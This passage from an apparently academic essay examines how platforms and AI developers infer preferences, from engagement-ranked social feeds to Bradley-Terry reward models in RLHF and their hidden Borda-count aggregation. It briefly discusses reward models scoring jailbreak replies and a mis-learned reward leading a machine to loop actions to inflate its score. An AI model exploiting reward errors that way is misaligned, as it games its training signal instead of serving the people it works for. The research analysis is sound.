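The sonar comparison is only partly reassuring, because a navigator can check her calculation by sailing up to the rock and nobody can check an inferred preference that way. Kleinberg and colleagues concede in a footnote that we can't hope to measure true preferences, and say that by "preferences" they mean what people would choose more deliberately and consciously. A platform can approximately measure this by asking people to reflect. But it is then predicting behaviour again, with survey answers in place of clicks, and it still needs a reason to think that the answers are closer than clicks to what Hannah wants.

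### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues tested how far Twitter's ranking departed from such answers. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The comparison matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking.

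Over all tweets, users liked the engagement ranking's selection slightly better than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement carried some information about what they said they wanted. For political tweets, users liked the engagement ranking's selection less than the newest tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it chose were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all topics, it chose more tweets that were hostile to one political side, and reading its selection left people feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site.

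Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets she had rated highest out of about twenty. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less abuse of her own side. The share of political tweets that attacked the other side stayed about the same, so people seem, on reflection, to have wanted less hostility towards their own side rather than less hostility overall.

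Agan and colleagues found that asking people for their preferences reduced bias towards their own race or religion, but here asking may have increased bias towards their own party. These results don't fit a simple account in which reflection makes people less prejudiced. People had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so few civil tweets from opponents may have been available. In a variant, the researchers ranked the less hostile tweet higher when a person had rated two equally. This greatly reduced hostility without narrowing the range of political views or overruling anyone's stated preferences.

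Some kinds of engagement also seem to be better evidence of what people want than others. Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed broadly matched their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. Among these posts, the ones that the feed's ranking promoted tended to go against their values, with a correlation of −0.15. A replication again found a mismatch for Democrats, but a very slight match for Republicans.

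People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. Their replies hardly did, and for Democrats the relationship was slightly negative, probably because people reply to posts to argue with them. If so, a system that weights replies heavily will respond to Hannah's objections to an insult by showing her more insults. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and their engagement data came from only 149 people. A post that clashes with someone's values also isn't necessarily unwelcome, since some people enjoy an argument. Still, using one choice rule for every kind of engagement looks like a mistake.

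### Changing the feed

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of five alternative feed rankings or to the normal ranking. A browser extension altered what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities like curiosity and compassion. Another replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to find valuable.

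On average, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That is small, but the gap has been growing by only about 0.6 degrees a year. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by 22 and 12 seconds a day, and time on X rose by 19. The platforms therefore lost little engagement, but people reported slightly worse experiences on social media, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on their well-being. The researchers chose the goal of the rankings, which was to reduce hostility between parties. Someone could support that goal while admitting that users didn't ask for it.

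Platforms have been moving towards asking users what they want. Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reports that Facebook added a "Not Interested" button to its short videos in October 2025. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback*, published in January 2026, describes a larger change. Facebook asks a random sample of viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. The company's earlier rules for inferring this from behaviour had a precision of 48.3 per cent, meaning that more than half of the videos they classed as a match were not, according to viewers' answers. A model trained on the answers raised precision to 63.2 per cent, and Facebook now uses its predictions to move videos up or down the feed.

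In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and engagement by 5.2 per cent. So it was possible to improve both at once on this platform, as the two-part model allows. But the survey was about interests, and a video about a celebrity's divorce may match Hannah's interests perfectly even if she isn't glad she watched it.

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another team at Meta, compared three survey questions. They asked some viewers whether a video matched their interests, others whether it was worth their time, and others how likely they were to come back for more like it. They recommend the third question because its answers best predicted who returned the next day. This test makes sense in the two-part model, where the considered self decides whether to open the app. But if Hannah opens it out of habit, or because her phone buzzes, her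 return is just more engagement. A company that picks its survey question this way is using behaviour to decide which stated preferences to believe.

### Should the considered self decide?

Stated preferences also have problems. Hannah may say she wants more foreign news because she would like to be the kind of person who reads it, then scroll past it for months. Economists have often distrusted such answers for this reason, and because people may say what they think the questioner wants to hear.

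People may also know too little about an option to say whether they want it, though this worry seems exaggerated for films. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that people predicted their own ratings of unseen films more accurately than recommender systems did. But these ratings are also something people say, so an aspirational viewer could correctly predict that she would give a worthy documentary five stars and still never want to watch another. The paper also cites an experiment in which showing people a predicted rating pulled their own ratings towards it, much as a default may anchor how much workers want to save. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that people adapt their preferences to limited circumstances. Someone who has only ever seen angry political posts may not think to ask for anything else.

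*Recommended Selves* (2026) gives the best reason to ask anyway. People have second-order preferences, or preferences about what to want. Hannah may click on every headline about what a star of the 1990s looks like now and wish that she didn't. The paper argues that no record of her clicks can reveal this wish, so a system that respected it would almost have to ask her. The argument is convincing for clicks, but not for all behaviour. If she sets herself a daily limit or switches off autoplay, that is some evidence of how she wants to use the app.

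Asking her still doesn't show that her considered answer should win. Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they treat the long-run self's preferences as the person's actual ones. They could instead have given her two conflicting sets of preferences, like Felicity's in Bernheim's example. Their choice is a value commitment, and it is open to the objection that Infante and colleagues made to the inner rational agent. The considered self also isn't always wiser. *The Inversion Problem* points out that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones in familiar situations where people are well practiced, and Hannah has been skipping dull videos for years.

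The ranking of the two feeds in the simplified example depends on this commitment. Suppose her impulsive self gets 0.5 of enjoyment from each item in feed one and 0.1 from each in feed two, and that a unit of this enjoyment counts for m units of considered value. Then

feed one = −3 + 5m

feed two = 1 + 0.2m

Feed two is better if m is below five-sixths, and feed one is better if m is above it. At m = 0 we have the original result, and at m = 1 engagement ranks the feeds correctly. The platform can't determine m from Hannah's scrolling. It could ask her to set m, but if the survey invites her to stop and think, her considered self will be the one answering.

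## Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

Companies that train language models can measure what people want more directly than a social media feed does, because they can pay raters to read answers and judge them. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about her bad plan to open a bakery. A rater sees two replies, one blunt and one tactful, and picks the better one. Engineers fit a reward model to many thousands of such choices, and it can then score any answer. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its answers score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

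In *Lecture 8* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert gives two reasons for using comparisons. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. Also, many questions, such as which of two poems is better, have no correct answer to check against.

### What the formula assumes about raters

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

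P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

Here r(a) is the reward for answer a. This is noisy rationality with two options and β set to 1, the same rule as in the lunch counter example. Engineers look for the rewards that make the raters' choices most probable.

Behaviour alone can't separate a reward from a choice rule, so engineers have to assume something about how raters choose. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single number describes how good a reply is for every rater. It also assumes that all raters' choices have the same kind of noise, so a tired rater's choice counts as much as a careful one's. It can't represent a rater who is torn between honesty and kindness, and it assumes that raters can judge a reply without knowing what the chatbot tells anyone else.

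The formula treats disagreement between raters as noise. If half the raters strongly prefer the blunt reply and half strongly prefer the other, the two replies get equal rewards, just as they would if every rater found them equally good and chose at random.

### A hidden vote

Suppose there is a third, evasive reply. Fifty-five per cent of the raters rank the blunt reply first, the tactful one second and the evasive one last. The other 45 per cent rank the tactful reply first, the evasive one second and the blunt one last. Each rater always chooses according to her ranking, and engineers show every pair equally often.

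The blunt reply beats each of the others 55 per cent of the time, so its average win rate is 0.55. The tactful reply beats the blunt reply 45 per cent of the time and always beats the evasive reply, for an average of 0.725. The evasive reply averages 0.225. The fitted reward is highest for the tactful reply, although a majority prefers the blunt one.

To see why, consider what the best fit has to satisfy. Engineers can improve the fit by raising an answer's reward whenever it wins more often than the formula predicts, and by lowering it whenever it wins less often. They stop when, for every answer a,

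Σ predicted wins of a = Σ actual wins of a

An answer's predicted wins rise with its reward, so answers with more actual wins get higher rewards. In this example, the fitted rewards are about 0.53 for the tactful answer, 0 for the blunt one and −0.99 for the evasive one.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Prediction from the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt over tactful | 55% | 37% |
| Blunt over evasive | 55% | 73% |
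| Tactful over evasive | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but the errors cancel out for each reply.

Ranking options by average win rate is equivalent to using the Borda count, an old voting rule. With three candidates, each voter gives two points to her favourite, one to her second choice and none to her last. Here tactful gets 1.45 points per voter, blunt 1.10 and evasive 0.45, each twice its average win rate.

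Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this holds whenever all pairs are equally common and the reward model's data omits something that affects raters' choices. Researchers now treat the result as standard. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) draws the more general lesson that every way of training on preferences implies some rule for collective decisions.

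A company could reasonably prefer the Borda winner, the tactful reply, because it offends fewer people. No rater ranks it last, while 45 per cent rank the blunt reply last. But the company should know that it is making this choice, and the Borda rule has some awkward properties.

The evasive reply affects the result even though everyone thinks it is worse than the tactful one. If the language model had never produced it, the blunt reply would have beaten the tactful one by 55 to 45. The result also depends on how often raters see each pair. If they saw blunt against tactful more than four and a half times as often as each of the other pairs, the blunt reply would come first, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

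Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 55 per cent pretend to prefer evasive to tactful, the win rates become 0.55 for blunt, 0.50 for evasive and 0.45 for tactful, so their favourite, blunt, wins. Raters paid by the hour have little reason to do this, but users who rate a chatbot's answers about an election might do it.

### Strength of feeling and mixed instructions

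Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American school students with college applications. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose these users make up 80 per cent of the total and each loses 0.5 in wasted attention by reading about the grant, while each of the others gains 10. Including the information has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 per user, but responses that include it lose four comparisons in five, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

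Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The standard fit does recover it if raters' departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. That condition is plausible for random slips of attention, but not for the Pell Grant, where a few people care far more than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving extra weight to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous, so underweighting extreme preferences is sometimes an advantage.

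Giving raters conflicting instructions causes the same problem as raters having conflicting tastes. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't include which instruction each rater had followed. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards and get a harmful answer.

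| Training data | Harmful reply scored above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their remedy was a model that gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, with a wider range where the two groups of raters disagree. When they judged each answer by the bottom of its range, the best version preferred the harmful reply in only 13.4 per cent of cases, with helpfulness accuracy of 66.2 per cent. This is a good result for jailbreaks, where extra caution does little harm. Applying the same rule everywhere would let whoever disliked an answer most veto it.

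### Judging the move instead of the outcome

Other research questions what raters are judging. Before engineers used comparisons on chatbots, they used them on short clips of robots and game characters, and assumed that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The standard model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, because that car has lost no reward so far.

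Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have certain results,

regret = V(start) − [reward during the clip + V(end)]

V is the highest total reward still available from that point. Suppose a delivery van receives a reward of −1 for each step and starts 10 steps from its destination, so V(start) is −10. If it drives two steps towards the destination, its reward is −2 and V(end) is −8, so its regret is 0. If it drives two steps away, its reward is also −2, but V(end) is −12, so its regret is 4. The standard model predicts that people will be indifferent between these clips.

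To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The regret model described people's choices better than the standard model, scoring 0.57 against 0.62 on the measure used for Centaur, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.69. It also led to nearly perfect driving more often when there were few comparisons, but this advantage shrank as the data grew, and both models led to nearly perfect driving when there were many.

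The regret model assumes that raters can recognise good behaviour. This is reasonable when they judge a van's moves on a grid, but much less so when someone who isn't a doctor judges a medical answer. The model also assumes that raters care more about the quality of a decision than its result, so it doesn't fit a rater who approves of buying a lottery ticket because the ticket won.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if raters judge regret while engineers assume they judge reward. The fitted "reward" then measures how far each action falls short of the best one, so the best action in any situation scores 0 and worse actions score below 0. If engineers learn these scores exactly, a machine that maximises their sum still chooses the best actions. If they learn them with errors, some actions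 may score above 0, and the machine may repeat the same loop of actions to keep increasing its total.

This helps to explain why the standard model works so well despite describing people badly. It also makes sense of why engineers training chatbots typically score each reply as if the conversation ended there. If raters have already considered how well a reply sets up the rest of the conversation, engineers are right to choose the reply with the highest score, though wrong to describe that score as an immediate reward. If it were an immediate reward, choosing this way would be short-sighted. The difference matters when the scores are used to measure what users gain, because if raters do look ahead, a perfect reply to someone with a hopeless problem would score as well as a perfect reply to someone with an easy one.

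### A set of rewards

If raters really disagree, engineers can fit a weighted set of reward functions instead of a single one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call such a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score one answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. For the bakery replies, two functions are enough: one with weight 0.55 that ranks blunt first, then tactful, then evasive, and one with weight 0.45 that ranks tactful first, then evasive, then blunt. Together they reproduce all three of the raters' percentages, which no single reward can do.

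Halpern and colleagues proved that a small set of reward functions can come close to perfect calibration. The number needed to keep the average squared error below ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε, however many raters there are. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in a reasonable time as the number of answers grows, even for a single prompt with the raters' percentages known exactly. Halpern and colleagues therefore built approximate sets, adding one reward model at a time to correct the errors left by the others. These sets matched raters' disagreements better than the best possible single reward that always picks the same winner.

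A calibrated set still doesn't show how individual raters rank the answers. Suppose raters split evenly on every pair of three answers. Half may rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A, which makes B everyone's second choice. Or half may rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A, which makes C everyone's second choice. Both cases produce the same pairwise data, so an engineer looking for a compromise can't tell whether it is B or C unless she asks each rater to rank all three. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that such ternary preferences are necessary when raters differ in unrecorded ways.

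A model can match the overall percentages while reversing the views of the groups behind them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two equally large groups, one in which 80 per cent prefer option A and another in which 20 per cent do. A model that swaps the two groups' views still gets the overall figure of 50 per cent right.

The company also has to decide how to use the set. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers, letting each user pick a viewpoint, or drawing a viewpoint at random according to its weight. The last method would give 55 per cent of would-be bakers the blunt reply. They also show how to remove reward functions that differ sharply from most raters' judgments, though this makes the set somewhat less well calibrated, and they keep the set small partly to avoid echo chambers. These precautions are sensible,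 but they involve deciding whose views to leave out.

### Conflict within one rater

A single rater may also want several things that don't combine into one score. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person with several priorities, each of which ranks decision rules that specify what a system would do in every case. When she compares two options, some of her priorities provide evidence for the first and some for the second. She is indifferent if the total evidence for the first (s⁺) and the total for the second (s⁻) are both small, and conflicted if they are both large and nearly equal.

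Bradley-Terry uses only the difference, s⁺ − s⁻. It therefore predicts the same choices for a rater with totals of 0.50 and 0.45, who may be deeply torn, as for a rater with totals of 0.06 and 0.01, who may hardly care. Flanigan and Si proved that Bradley-Terry is the special case of their model in which neither indifference nor conflict can occur and a case can be judged on each priority without reference to the other cases.

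Pairwise comparisons can't reveal some priorities. A rater might want a chatbot's stories to feature women and men equally often as doctors. When she compares a story about a woman with an otherwise identical story about a man, this priority doesn't determine which is better, because that depends on the other stories. Flanigan and Si proved that if such a priority favours each option equally strongly across all the things the system might do elsewhere, its only effect on her comparisons is to make her other priorities look weaker, which an engineer can't distinguish from noisier answers. No number of comparisons would reveal whether she gives balance no weight or 99 per cent of the weight.

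The fitted reward can recommend an outcome that the rater values far less than the best one. Suppose the chatbot writes just two stories, and the rater puts a weight of 0.9 on having one doctor of each sex and 0.1 on a mild liking for stories about men. She values one of each at 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and two men at only 0.1. Her comparisons reveal only the mild liking, so the fitted reward recommends two men. In Flanigan and Si's own example, which has the same structure, a rule for sharing out two goods ends up giving both to the person's family.

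A slight preference for one group does show up in pairwise comparisons, but in a misleading way. If a rater wants 55 per cent of the doctors to be women, she will tend to pick the woman in each comparison, and the fitted reward will favour a woman every time.

These proofs assume that the rater weighs all possible backgrounds evenly. A real rater may know that chatbots tend to write about male doctors and take this into account when choosing. Her answers would then contain information about balance, but an engineer would need to know her assumptions to extract it.

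Flanigan and Si also simulated people with five priorities who had to choose between recipients of a scarce good. When undecided, the simulated people tossed a coin, followed their top priority or favoured whoever resembled them. The estimated weights of their priorities were then off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. Decisions based on these weights lost at most 2.6 per cent of what was at stake on average, but the worst single decisions lost between 17 and 39 per cent.

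Letting simulated people say "I can't decide" made the estimated weights much more accurate. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error in the weights (on a scale from 0 to 2) fell to 0.014 after 100 questions. It was 0.16 when people always chose, exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes, and 0.34 when the researchers discarded undecided answers. Asking people whether they were indifferent or conflicted added almost nothing. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, though, and real raters might say they can't decide just to save effort.

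Some evidence suggests that real people are often undecided. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts of 20 people thinking aloud about which of two patients should get a kidney. Eighteen hesitated, changed direction or said the choice was hard in at least one of three comparisons. Raters comparing bakery advice probably have less difficulty choosing.

### Standards instead of preferences

All these proposals try to learn preferences better, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making preferences the target at all. They call "preference" a thin concept because it captures that someone ranks one thing above another, but not why. One rater may prefer a tactful reply to a blunt one because she thinks kindness matters more than candour, and another because she thinks people ignore blunt advice. If research showed that blunt advice works better, only the second would have a reason to switch. A reward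 model trained on their choices can't predict which rater that would be.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people's values can always be measured on the same scale. Their example is someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may think neither is better without thinking they are equally good. A single reward function has to rank one above the other or score them equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead model a person as evaluating the options by each of her values, weighing those values against each other as far as she can, and then deciding.

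They mainly propose aligning each AI system with standards suited to its social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose assistant would aim at the ideal of a good assistant, and other systems would have other standards. This applies pluralism about purposes to the target of training. Some raters of the bakery replies were judging what they would like to hear, and others were judging what would help. Asking about a role removes that part of the disagreement, so the same raters might agree that a bank's loan adviser should be blunt.

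Negotiating a standard for assistants doesn't remove all disagreement. People who want good assistants disagree about how far an assistant should defer to a user who is making a mistake, and someone has to decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if it fails. Engineers would also need to train a system to meet the standard. An obvious way is to ask raters which of two replies meets it better, but engineers would then be fitting a Bradley-Terry model again, though to answers to a better question.

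Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept rewards for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or buying groceries, where people willingly trade cost against quality. They point out that raters usually judge something specific, such as how well a reply follows instructions, and that their scores are a reasonable guide within that context. They object to treating the scores as a measure of what is good for the user overall.

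### Why the simple model survives

Reinforcement learning needs one number to maximise, and the Bradley-Terry model provides it. Lambert says that reducing preferences to rewards made the problem tractable, but he also blames this reduction for many of the biases in trained models. Another advantage of the simple model is that its failures are fairly easy to find. An engineer who has several raters for each pair can compare their choices with the model's predictions. In the bakery example, she would see that the model predicts blunt will be chosen over tactful 37 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 55 per cent. A model with more parameters might fit the same data for the wrong reasons.

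This check tests only the forecast. Even a model that predicted all three percentages perfectly would not settle which reply to give, and each alternative relies on a value judgement to decide that. The regret model ranks good decisions above lucky outcomes. A calibrated set requires a rule for choosing among its members, a model of several priorities requires a list of them, and someone has to set role-based standards. Wu and Bodhwani grant that combining preferences into one score can be useful when a system has to act, but insist that researchers say whose preferences define success. Of the 70 works they reviewed on pluralistic alignment and neighbouring topics, only 29 specified both a pluralistic goal and a real group of people to measure it against.

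I think the defence succeeds for narrow tasks on which raters mostly agree. On contested questions, the fact that every alternative also involves value judgments is a reason to state those judgments. Bradley-Terry's are hard to see because fitting the model implicitly chooses the Borda count, and few engineers who fit it would say they had made that choice.

Current practice still relies heavily on the Bradley-Terry formula. According to Lambert, almost everyone who trains on human preferences uses pairwise rankings, reducing each to a chosen and a rejected answer to fit the formula. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but starts from the same formula. Engineers have tried thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, feedback on individual words and written criticism, but Lambert says they seldom use these extensively.

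The formula has less influence in areas like mathematics and programming, where engineers can check answers automatically and directly reward a correct solution or a passed test. They also build comparisons without raters, for instance by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. The hidden vote does no harm in these comparisons because nobody disagrees about the winner. Human comparisons remain important for tone, clarity and taste, where people disagree most. Outsiders can't tell how individual companies handle this disagreement because companies rarely publish their data or instructions to raters.

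Raters already provide some of the missing information. Lambert describes one rating scale with a middle option for "about the same" and another, used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude, with eight points and no middle option, so raters had to favor one answer. Both scales record how strongly a rater prefers an answer, but engineers lose that information, and any ties, when they convert the ratings into winners and losers.
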